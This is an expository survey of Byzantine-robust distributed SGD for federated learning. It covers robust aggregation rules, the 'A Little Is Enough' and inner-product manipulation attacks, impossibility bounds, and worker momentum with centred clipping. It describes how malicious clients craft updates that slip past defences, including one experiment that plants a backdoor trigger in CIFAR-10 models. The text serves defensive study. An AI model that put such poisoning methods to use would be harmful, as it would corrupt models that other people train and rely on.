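# History-based defences against Byzantine attacks in distributed SGD, and the obstacles to using them in cross-device federated learning

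## Distributed training, Byzantine clients and the two kinds of federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends out an improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with phones and tablets in mind. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method too.

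The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check that an update is genuine. A client that may send anything, through fault or malice, is called Byzantine, and researchers have designed many ways to limit the damage such clients do. One family, the history-based defences, uses updates from earlier rounds to judge or combine the current ones. The original proofs for these defences cover a fixed group of clients that all report in every round. A phone keyboard's model is trained on millions of devices that each take part a few times at most, and it is far from obvious that a history-based defence can work there.

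### Gradient descent on one machine and on many

Training means choosing a model's parameters so that the loss, a number that measures the model's errors, becomes small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps. Suppose a model has one parameter w and must fit three data points, 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(w − x)² on a point x. The gradient, the slope of the loss, is w − x. At w = 0 the gradient over all three points is the average of −2, −4 and −9, which is −5, and a step against it moves w up towards 5, the best value. SGD draws one point at random, say 4, and steps against that point's gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.4; the other two draws would have taken it to 0.2 or 0.9. Each step is noisy, but on average it equals the step that uses all three points, and it takes a third of the work. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and its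 gradient is a vector with one entry for each, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

Distributed SGD divides this work among n clients. In each round the server broadcasts the current parameters, and every client computes a stochastic gradient on its own data and uploads it. The server then averages the n gradients and takes one step against the average.

In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed to reduce communication, the server picks only a random fraction of the clients in each round, and each chosen client takes many SGD steps on its own data before uploading its model. The server then averages the models, giving more weight to clients with more examples. If every client takes just one step, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, so distributed SGD is the simplest case of federated averaging. In both methods, the server has to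 combine a set of vectors into one.

### What one client can do to an average

Suppose that five clients each send a single number. Four honest ones send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.0. If the fifth sends −9, the average of all five is −1, and the model moves the same distance in the opposite direction. A single client can make the average of n numbers equal any value U by sending nU minus the sum of the other numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that the same holds for vectors of any length and for every weighted sum in which no weight is zero. Choosing the weights more carefully therefore doesn't help unless the server knows which client's weight to set to zero.

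The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can behave arbitrarily. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, include crashes, faulty hardware and bad connections, but the usual threat model assumes something worse. Byzantine clients can send any vector, know the algorithm and the honest clients' messages, and can coordinate what they send. Few real attackers could do all of this, but a guarantee against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

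The model also makes several assumptions that help the defender. The server is honest. The fraction δ of clients that are Byzantine is below one half, because a Byzantine majority could pass itself off as the honest group and push the result as far as it wished. The set of Byzantine clients is the same in every round. Every client also takes part in every round. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, rounds are synchronous, every honest client contributes to each one, and the server substitutes a vector of zeros if a Byzantine client sends nothing.

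### Robust aggregation rules and a test for them

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with an estimate that stays close to the honest clients' mean even when some inputs are arbitrary. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each vector entry separately. The trimmed mean drops a set share of the largest and smallest values in each entry and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analysed both. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) proposed it for this use in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. It stays near the honest inputs as long as the corrupted ones carry less than half of the total weight.

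Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, outputs one of its inputs unchanged. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, Krum scores each input by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the input with the lowest score. The guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours to prevent collusion. If it counted distances to all inputs, several Byzantine clients could send distant vectors that shift the centre of the whole set, and another could place its own vector at the new centre and be selected.

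On the five numbers above, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians both give 1.0, the trimmed mean with one value off each end gives 0.93, and Krum gives 1.1. All are close to the honest mean, but a proof about training needs to know how close a rule will stay in general. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, supplied a test. Let at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs be honest, and let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest inputs. A rule passes with constants δ_max and c if, for every δ up to δ_max, its output x̂ satisfies

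E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²,

where x̄ is the mean of the honest inputs and E denotes the expected value. In the example the honest numbers lie at most 0.5 apart, so ρ² is 0.25 and δρ² is 0.05. Krum's squared error is 0.01. The plain average has a squared error of 4, which the fifth client could make as large as it pleased, so no constant c will do.

The bound does not depend on the number of clients, so adding more of them with δ unchanged does not reduce the error. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable, since no rule can guarantee an error below the order of δρ². A defender can still reduce ρ² by making the honest inputs more alike.

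The test also requires a rule to return the exact mean when δ is zero. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. With many clients the mean is near 0, but the medians and Krum return +1 or −1 even though nobody is attacking. Most existing rules failed the test for similar reasons. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a fix in which the server shuffles the inputs, averages them in small groups of s, and applies the rule to the group averages. This divides the honest spread ρ² by s, but can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by up to s. With bucketing, Krum passes for δ below a quarter and both medians pass for δ below a half, though the bound for the coordinate-wise median grows with the number of parameters.

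*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives each aggregation rule a single score, κ*, which is the worst possible ratio between the rule's squared error and the variance of the honest inputs. When f of n clients are Byzantine, no rule can score below f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.01 for one Byzantine client among 100. Krum scores at least 0.98 here, so its squared error can be about as large as the honest variance even with only one attacker. The paper also gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Practitioners have long preferred this variant, which averages several of the inputs Krum ranks best instead of keeping only one.

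### Noise and heterogeneity

Honest inputs differ from one another for two reasons. The first is gradient noise, which arises because each client computes its gradient from a random sample of its data. It is measured by σ², the variance of a client's stochastic gradient around its true gradient, the one it would get from all its data. The second is heterogeneity, which arises because clients have different data. It is measured by ζ², the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean.

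We can apply the earlier loss, ½(w − x)² at w = 0, to clients whose pooled data are half zeros and half tens. If every client holds both values in equal number, each draw gives a gradient of 0 or −10 and every client's true gradient is −5, so σ² is 25 and ζ² is 0. If half the clients hold only zeros and the other half only tens, no client has any noise, but their true gradients are 0 or −10, so σ² is 0 and ζ² is 25.

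In a single round with many clients, the server receives about the same messages in both cases, half of them 0 and half −10. The cases can be told apart over several rounds, because each client's messages vary around −5 in the first case and stay the same in the second. Averaging a client's gradients over more samples or more rounds therefore reduces σ² but does not change ζ². Karimireddy and colleagues point out in their bucketing paper that larger batches make the median-like rules work when clients have the same data, but not when the data differ.

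When clients send fresh gradients, the squared distance between two honest inputs averages about 2σ² + 2ζ². This is the ρ² of the test, and it determines how far an attacker can move the result in one round without standing out. A time-coupled attack uses that margin to push slightly in the same direction every round. With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its own past gradients, which shrinks the part of the margin due to σ².

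### Organisations and phones

Neither the threat model nor the test specifies who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguished two settings, cross-silo and cross-device, and most later work has kept its names and typical figures for them.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 2 to 100 organisations or data centres | up to 10¹⁰ phones or similar devices |
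| Present in one round | almost all | 50 to 5,000 |
| State | clients carry information from round to round | none; the usual assumption is a fresh sample of devices each round |
| Identity | each client has a name by which the server can reach it | no client identifiers |

Descriptions of the cross-silo setting have changed little. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations, while Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, give a range of 2 to 100 clients and expect each to take part in the entire training. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) gives the same range. Clients' identities are more firmly established in practice than the table suggests. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed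 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. All described established relationships under legal contracts, with penalties for violations, and in every deployment a single trusted party coordinated the training.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed production figures for cross-device training from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google trained a Japanese language model on its older system for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. In that time 35.5 million devices were available, so a single round reached about one in 5,500 of them. Only 8.5 million ever contributed, a little over twice each on average. For an English model, a device could have taken part in at most 8 of the first 5,000 rounds, with at least 561 rounds between one appearance and the next. The assumption that a device appears only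 once is therefore somewhat too strong, but if a server stored a device's last update, that update would be hundreds of rounds out of date when the device returned.

Some of this sparseness is deliberate. Google made each device wait before taking part again, six days in the English case, because the training had to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one device's data. That limit is easier to meet when each device takes part rarely. In Google's newer system, a device uploads its encrypted training data once, and protected server hardware runs all the rounds. This let Daly and colleagues space the uses of each upload as widely as possible, with at most 3 uses in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart.

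The lack of identifiers has a similar origin. McMahan and colleagues noted in the founding paper that averaging does not require knowing the source of an update, so clients could send their updates through an anonymising network and the server could discard them after use. Secure aggregation goes further, using a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Methods that keep a record for each client need to know which client sent each update. They also assume that the server can return to the same clients regularly, as Tian, Smith and Kira (2022) observe of algorithms for heterogeneous data in *FedFOR*. This assumption fails when the pool of clients is very large.

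Cross-device training thus differs from cross-silo training in how many clients there are, how often they participate, whether they keep state between rounds, and whether the server can identify them. Which of these differences matter for a history-based defence?

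## Attacks spread over many rounds, and why single-round defences fail

A robust aggregation rule keeps the server's estimate near the honest clients' mean in each round, but a small error can still ruin training if it points the same way every time. Two attacks published in 2019 exploited such errors to defeat the leading single-round rules. In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no defence can reach the best model on every problem unless it uses information about which client sent which update. The lack of client identifiers in cross-device training is therefore a serious obstacle.

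### A push of one standard deviation

Suppose that a model has one parameter w and a loss of ½w², so that the gradient is w and the best value is 0. At w = 1 the honest clients' gradients have a mean of 1, and because of noise they have a standard deviation of 10. A fifth of the clients are Byzantine and all send −9, which is exactly one standard deviation below the honest mean. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 16% of honest gradients are lower than that. In a round of 100 clients, some 13 honest ones would look more suspicious than any attacker. Yet the average of all the gradients is

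0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1,

and a step against it moves w up, away from 0. Training runs backwards.

If the attackers always send a value 10 below the honest mean, the average gradient at any w is w − 2. The model therefore drifts from 1 to 2 and stays there. A model that started at 50 would also settle at 2.

The robust rules do worse than the average here. With many clients, the median at w = 1 is about −2.2, and the trimmed mean, which drops a fifth of the values from each end, is about −2.1. Trimming removes only honest values from the top and, from the bottom, all the honest values below −9 but only some of the attackers' values. The attackers' remaining values then carry more weight.

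Both rules still meet their guarantees. The squared distance between two honest gradients averages 200, so the test for robust rules allows a squared error of c × 0.2 × 200, or 40c. The median's squared error is only about 10. But the squared length of the true gradient is 1, and a squared error ten times that size can easily reverse the direction of the step. Any successful training run eventually reaches this point, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near the best model while the noise remains.

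Honest noise also pushes the model the wrong way in many rounds, but its direction varies at random, so the shifts largely cancel. In a round of 100 clients, noise shifts the average by about 0.9. Over 100 rounds at the same w, these shifts would add up to about 9, whereas the attackers' shift of 2 per round would add up to 200.

### The two standard attacks

*A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, the usual tests for a history-based defence, share one formula, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out. In every round, each Byzantine client sends

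ḡ + ζa,

where ḡ is an estimate of the honest mean, a is a direction and ζ is a fixed number. In *A Little Is Enough*, a is minus the standard deviation of the honest gradients, taken separately for each coordinate. In inner-product manipulation, a is −ḡ, so the attackers send (1 − ζ)ḡ, which points against the honest mean once ζ exceeds 1. With a single parameter the two can coincide: the −9 above is the first attack with ζ = 1 and the second with ζ = 10.

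Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how many standard deviations (ζ) attackers can shift their value from the mean before a median-like rule rejects it. For their value to be the median, some honest clients' values must lie even further out. Suppose that 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients beyond them. Under a normal distribution, 4% of values (two in 50) lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest shift that avoids rejection is 1.75. If all clients have similar data, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data on the machines they control, without seeing anyone else's messages.

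Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. In a model with d parameters, each with noise of variance s², the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2ds². The squared distance between an honest vector and one shifted ζ standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate is about (1 + ζ²)ds². When ζ is at most 1, the attackers are no further from the honest clients than the honest clients are from each other. The attackers also send identical vectors, and the zero distance between them improves their Krum scores.

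Baruch and colleagues ran their tests with 51 clients on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, the same proportions as in the example above. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. Under attack, it lost 66% of that accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan (a combination of Krum and a trimmed mean) and 45% with the trimmed mean. It lost only 28% with plain averaging, because including the honest clients' updates in the average reduced the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Averaging is still unsafe, since a single client can set the average to any value. With Krum, the model lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the clients were Byzantine.

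A much smaller change was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Twelve of the 51 clients were malicious, and they kept their changes within 0.2 standard deviations. Under Krum, the resulting CIFAR-10 model gave the attackers' answer for 95% of images with a small bright square in one corner. An operator with no earlier result for comparison might well accept the model's 52.5% accuracy on ordinary images.

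*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) starts from the fact that a step reduces the loss only if the aggregated vector and the true gradient have a positive inner product, which means that they point in broadly the same direction. Earlier guarantees limited only the distance between the two. In the example above, attackers who send −0.1 instead of −9 barely affect the average, which is 0.78. But the median is exactly −0.1, which has the wrong sign, because about 37% of all values lie below −0.1 and about 43% above it. The paper gives a similar example for Krum, with six honest values between 0 and 0.5 and three Byzantine values at −0.1. The honest mean is 0.22, but Krum selects −0.1 because the Byzantine values are close together and near the lower honest ones.

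Their experiments on CIFAR-10 had 25 clients, of which 12 were Byzantine in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum. Both rules failed. Krum rejected large multiples of the reversed gradient but was vulnerable to small ones. The median was most vulnerable to large multiples, and it stopped making progress even when the attackers sent only zeros.

### Permutation invariance and the lower bound

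All of these rules judge each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can resist the attacks. Their proof covers a broader class of methods, the permutation-invariant algorithms. To define this class, we can arrange all the gradients of a training run in a table with one row per round and one column per client, where a Byzantine client's entries may be any vectors. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when we shuffle the entries within each row, even if we shuffle each row differently. Such an algorithm can use everything in the table except which entries in different rows came from the same client. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Krum all belong to this class.

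The theorem applies to losses that are μ-strongly convex, meaning that the loss rises at least as fast as ½μ times the squared distance from its lowest point. These are among the easiest losses to minimise, and ½w² is one of them, with μ = 1. For every permutation-invariant algorithm there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which its output x̃ after t rounds satisfies

E[f(x̃)] − f(x*) ≥ Ω(δσ²/μ),

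where f is the loss, x* is the best model and Ω means "at least a constant times". The right-hand side does not shrink as t grows, so longer training does not help. Nor does it help if all honest clients have the same data, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) emphasises, because the problems in the proof have no heterogeneity.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server but have different best models. Suppose there are 200 clients, of which up to 48 may be Byzantine, so δ = 0.24, and let σ = 10 and μ = 1.

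- In the first situation, every client is honest. A client's gradient at w is usually w, but with probability 0.04 it is w − 50. The mean gradient is w − 2, so the best model is w = 2.
- In the second, 152 honest clients have no noise and always send w, so the best model is w = 0. The 48 Byzantine clients imitate the noise of the first situation. In each round they draw a random number, 8 on average, from the distribution that the count of low gradients would have had there. That many of them send w − 50 and the rest send w.

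In both situations the server receives about eight low values per round among some 192 ordinary ones, and the counts vary in the same way. A permutation-invariant algorithm therefore behaves identically in both. If it settles on w = 2, it has no excess loss in the first situation and an excess loss of 2 in the second, while w = 1 gives an excess loss of ½ in both. In general, the two best models lie σ√(δ/6)/μ apart, and since the loss grows with μ times the squared distance, the unavoidable error is of order δσ²/μ.

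The attackers' vectors in this proof lie about five standard deviations from the mean. A rule that discarded vectors that far out would find the right model in the second situation, but in the first it would discard honest gradients needed to reach the best value of 2, and would settle on 0 instead.

A server that knows which client sent each value can easily tell the two situations apart. After 100 rounds, only about 3 of the 200 clients will never have sent a low value in the first situation, compared with at least 152 in the second.

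The theorem requires the number of Byzantine clients, δn, to be at least 4(1 + ln t), so that there are enough attackers to imitate the noise in every round. The 48 attackers in the example meet this condition for nearly 60,000 rounds, but 11 Byzantine clients out of 25 meet it for only five. The condition is stricter than necessary for small groups because the proof uses a loose estimate. With 25 clients and the noise that the proof prescribes, more than 11 honest clients would draw the rare value in only about one round in 20 million, so the argument works for a training run of any realistic length.

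The set of Byzantine clients is fixed throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different clients could be Byzantine in each round, the same bound would hold for every algorithm, including those that track identities.

### Memory without identities

The paper's bound applies to any permutation-invariant method. This includes methods that use only the current round and treat all clients alike, but also many methods that use history. A server could store every vector it ever received and still gain nothing against the attackers in the proof if it had no record of which vectors came from the same client. The paper's introduction describes the result as a limit on methods that ignore history, and Karimireddy and colleagues used the word "memory-less" in their conference slides.

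The important distinction is therefore between per-client and aggregate memory. Per-client memory is a record tied to one client, such as a running average of that client's gradients or a score for its past behaviour. Aggregate memory is a record of past combined updates, which does not show which client contributed what. An algorithm that keeps only aggregate memory is permutation-invariant if it combines each round's gradients symmetrically.

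Server momentum is the simplest case. The server aggregates the gradients of each round and then keeps a running average of the results:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · AGG(g₁, …, g_n),

where AGG is the aggregation rule and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long the memory lasts. If we shuffle the gradients within a round, AGG gives the same output, and so m_t does not change either. The running average smooths out random errors, but it has no effect on a constant one. In the opening example the plain average is −1 in expectation in every round at w = 1, so a running average of these results also tends to −1.

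Centred clipping, an aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a less obvious case because it uses past rounds to judge current gradients. The server starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's aggregate. It moves any gradient further than a radius τ from v towards v until the distance is τ, and then averages the gradients. When clients send raw gradients, the server keeps only v between rounds, which does not identify individual clients, and the rule is permutation-invariant.

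We can test it on the example, holding the model at w = 1 and starting from the ideal guess, v = 1. With a radius of 20, the attackers' −9 is 10 away from the guess and is not clipped, while clipping affects high and low honest values equally, so the result is −1. A radius of 5 clips the attackers' values to −4 and gives a result of 0. But the next round then starts from 0 rather than 1, and the guess keeps falling each round until it reaches about −2.3. The smaller radius slows the attack but eventually gives a worse result than the −1 from the larger radius.

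Worker momentum gets round the bound by having each client average its own gradients over time before the server aggregates them. This reduces the noise in honest gradients that hides the attackers. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) observes that averaging over time before or after aggregation gives the same result if the server takes a plain average, because that operation is linear. With a median or another non-linear rule, the order changes the result. The defence therefore requires both worker momentum and a robust rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on three image datasets with four attacks, in which the combination worked best and either part alone did poorly against some of the attacks.

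With worker momentum, the server can take the median of the vectors it receives without knowing which client sent each one. The bound still does not apply, because the definition concerns the clients' gradients rather than the vectors the server receives. If two clients swapped gradients in one round, both of their running averages would change, and the median could change with them. The method does, however, require each client to keep its own average and return in later rounds to use it, and a phone that takes part only once has no past gradients to average.

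### The demonstration on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested several permutation-invariant methods against the attack of Baruch and colleagues. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, with 25 clients and batches of 32 images per client. The methods included the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and centred clipping, each applied to raw gradients. All of them ended well below the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers, even centred clipping, which starts each round from the previous aggregate.

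The size of the fall is less certain. Slides by Karimireddy and colleagues put it at 20 to 60% for what appears to be the same experiment, but they label the data MNIST. The number of attackers is also unclear, because the main text gives 5 for this attack and the appendix gives 11. The appendix puts the push at 1.06 standard deviations. The formula for the largest safe push gives that figure with 11 attackers, but only about 0.25 with 5. The fall therefore probably reflects an attack by 44% of the clients, close to the most that any defence could withstand.

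Neural networks are not strongly convex, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without meeting its assumptions. It does confirm that a practical attack, designed without reference to the proof, can do serious damage to the same class of methods.

### How much damage the bound allows

The theorem guarantees only that each algorithm does badly on at least one problem. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which extends worker momentum to a newer optimiser, interprets the result in this limited way. The error is also finite for any given μ. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error, although they write that attackers can eventually cause divergence. The bound grows without limit only as μ approaches zero and the loss becomes flatter around its minimum.

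Single-round rules can come close to this floor. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) analysed SGD with a robust rule and no momentum. They proved that when the clients' data are alike, the error on strongly convex losses falls to the order of κσ²/μ, where κ is the rule's worst ratio of squared error to honest variance. For the best rules, κ is close to δ when attackers are few, so the result matches the lower bound up to a constant. The resulting model is useful but permanently worse than it could have been. Weaker rules have a weaker guarantee, and Ruan and colleagues constructed a rule for which the error does remain at the order of κσ²/μ, even when κ is much larger than δ.

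The floor is proportional to σ², so a defender can lower it by reducing the noise. The simplest way is for each client to compute its gradient from more examples. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows the same effect in its analysis. In the opening example, batches 100 times larger would cut the standard deviation from 10 to 1. Attackers who stayed one standard deviation from the mean would then send 0 at w = 1, and the average would be 0.8, which has the right sign. The model would settle at 0.2 instead of 2, with a hundredth of the excess loss. Each round would take 100 times as much computation, and each client would need enough data to fill the batches.

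Ruan and colleagues saw the effect of batch size when they trained a small network on MNIST with 17 clients and no attackers. With one image per batch and similar data across clients, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging without worker momentum, but came close to it with momentum. With 64 images per batch, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging because the clients' data differed strongly in that test.

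The lower bound also assumes that clients send only fresh gradients whose noise does not shrink. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In most rounds of its method, Byz-VR-MARINA, each client computes how much the gradient on a batch of its data has changed since the previous model. It adds this change to the server's last aggregate and sends the sum. In occasional randomly chosen rounds, every client instead computes the exact gradient on its entire dataset. As training converges, successive models become nearly identical, and so do the changes that honest clients report. If their data are alike, the variation that hid the attackers disappears, and the method can reach any desired accuracy.

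Byz-VR-MARINA is an exception to the rule that a defence needs per-client memory, because it stores only an aggregate and its server treats all clients alike. However, clients must occasionally process their whole datasets, and the original analysis assumes that every client participates in every round.

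## Worker momentum and centred clipping

After proving their lower bound, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed combining worker momentum with a robust aggregation rule, a defence to which the bound does not apply. Any rule that meets their criterion for robust aggregation can be used, but they recommend centred clipping.

### What averaging over time does to the noise

In round t a client computes a fresh gradient g_t and updates its momentum m:

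m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t.

The worker then sends the momentum m_t in place of the gradient g_t. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights of older gradients shrink. At β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081.

Suppose that the model barely moves, so that the client's true gradient stays the same, and that the noise in each round is independent of the noise in the others. The momentum then has the same mean as a single gradient, once it has run for long enough. Its variance V follows from the update. The old momentum and the new gradient are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. When the average has settled, V no longer changes from one round to the next:

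V = β²V + (1 − β)²σ².

Solving for V gives

V = σ²(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

At β = 0.9 the variance is σ²/19, and at β = 0.99 it is σ²/199. The client gets the precision of a batch 19 or 199 times larger without doing more work in any round.

In the earlier example, the honest gradients had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, and a fifth of the clients sent −9. Averaging each client's gradients over time brings the honest clients' values closer together but leaves the attackers' value at −9, because the attackers send the same value every time.

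| β | Standard deviation of honest momentum | Distance from honest mean to −9, in standard deviations | Median of all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.8 |

At β = 0.9, an honest client among 100 would send a value below −9 in only about one round in 2,000. The median now has the right sign, and the attackers cannot lower it further by choosing a different value, since it depends only on how many clients' values lie below it.

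Attackers who know about the momentum would send values closer to the honest mean than −9. If they again stay one standard deviation below it, they can send 0.3 at β = 0.99, and even a plain average would be 0.86. The model would then settle at 0.14 instead of 2. Its excess loss would be 199 times smaller, the same factor by which momentum reduces the variance. To remove the remaining error, β has to approach 1 as training goes on.

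The average also takes many rounds to settle. If a client's first momentum is its first gradient, the standard deviation at β = 0.99 starts at 10, falls to 3.8 by round 100, and reaches 0.9 by round 300.

### Old gradients belong to old models

The calculation above assumed a fixed model, but the model changes during training. A gradient from 50 rounds ago gives the slope at the model as it was then. The gradients in a running average are β/(1 − β) rounds old on average, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99.

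The effect appears with the loss ½w², no noise and no attackers. In this example, w starts at 1, the momentum starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Without momentum, w shrinks by a tenth each round. With β = 0.99, the momentum still reflects the large early gradients when w reaches 0, so the model overshoots to about −0.6 and then swings back and forth. The overshoot disappears if the step size is below about (1 − β)/4, which is 0.0025 here.

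The step size η and 1 − β therefore have to shrink together. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lη in their proof, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change as the model moves. Momentum averages gradients over roughly 1/(1 − β) rounds. In that time the model moves by about 1/(8L) times the length of the gradient, so the gradient changes by at most about an eighth. With this setting, reducing the variance to a tenth requires reducing the step size to a tenth as well.

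The same paper describes a way to update old gradients as the model changes. In each round, the client computes the gradient of its current batch at both the new model and the previous one, and adds the difference to its old average before mixing in the new gradient. With this correction, the bound on the squared length of the gradient falls in proportion to T^(−2/3) over T rounds, instead of T^(−1/2). Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes about 32 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times. The correction doubles the number of gradients the client computes per round, and the proof assumes that the gradient on each batch, not just the average over all data, changes smoothly with the model.

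Other researchers have applied the running average twice, which is called double momentum. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) does this with clients that compress their messages. The second average halves the remaining variance but doubles the average age of the gradients. A single average with half the value of 1 − β would have about the same variance and age, so the second average helps little against plain gradient noise, though it may help more against other kinds of error. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines double momentum with a robust rule for training under differential privacy, where clients clip their updates and add their own noise. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than on average,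 but it assumes that very large gradient errors are rare.

### Centred clipping

Momentum makes the honest workers' vectors similar, but the server still needs a rule to combine them. Centred clipping takes the n momenta m₁, …, m_n, a radius τ and a starting guess v, and proceeds as follows.

1. Set v to the aggregate from the previous round.
2. For each client, compute the difference m_i − v. If it is longer than τ, shorten it to length τ and keep its direction. In symbols, c_i = (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).
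3. Average the n shortened differences and add the result to v.
4. Output v, or repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new v.

With a radius of τ = 1, for example, clipping scales a difference of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). A client can move the result in any direction it chooses, but by at most τ/n in a single pass.

In the example from the first section, the honest clients sent 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the Byzantine client sent −9. Suppose the guess is 0.8 and the radius is 0.5. The differences from the guess are −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and −9.8. Clipping changes only the last, to −0.5, and the result would be the same if the Byzantine client had sent −9,000. The clipped differences average 0.06, so the output is 0.86. Further passes bring it to 0.875, compared with an honest mean of 1.0.

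With a radius of 20, the server clips nothing and the output is the plain average, −1. With a radius of 0.1, it clips most of the honest differences too, so the guess rises by only 0.02 in the first pass, although it eventually reaches 1.0, the median. Centred clipping therefore behaves more like the average or more like a median (in several dimensions, the geometric median), depending on the radius τ. A small radius is safer against attackers, but the output is slow to follow the honest clients when their mean changes.

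Karimireddy and colleagues derived the best clipping radius τ by balancing two errors. Attackers who make up a share δ of the clients can shift the average by about δτ. Clipping also shifts the honest mean, by at most about ρ²/τ, where ρ² again bounds the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. The first error grows with τ and the second shrinks, so they balance at τ = ρ/√δ. Both are then √δ · ρ, and the squared error is of order δρ², which is small enough to pass the test for robust rules.

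The rule needs a reasonable guess to start from. For δ up to 0.1, the paper proves that after l passes the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7δ)^l · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²,

where v₀ is the first guess and x̄ the honest mean. The first part shrinks with each pass as long as 9.7δ is below 1. If the guess is already within about ρ of the honest mean, a single pass is enough, and the previous aggregate should usually be that close when the model moves slowly.

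Momentum also makes the centre harder for attackers to move. In the running example with raw gradients and a radius of 5, the centre fell round by round from 1 to about −2.3. With β = 0.99 and a radius of 2, and the model again held at w = 1, the server clips the attackers' −9 to −1 in the first round and outputs 0.6. In later rounds the centre falls a little further but stops near 0.5, where the pull of the honest clients balances that of the attackers. The smaller radius is possible only because the honest momenta lie so close together.

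Centred clipping also keeps unusual honest inputs that median-like rules discard. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on a version of the MNIST digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with 16 clients, one image per batch and no attackers. With Krum or either median, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy stopped at 75%, their share of the data. With centred clipping, accuracy was not limited to 75%. Centred clipping also needs little computation, which grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients.

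### The convergence theorem

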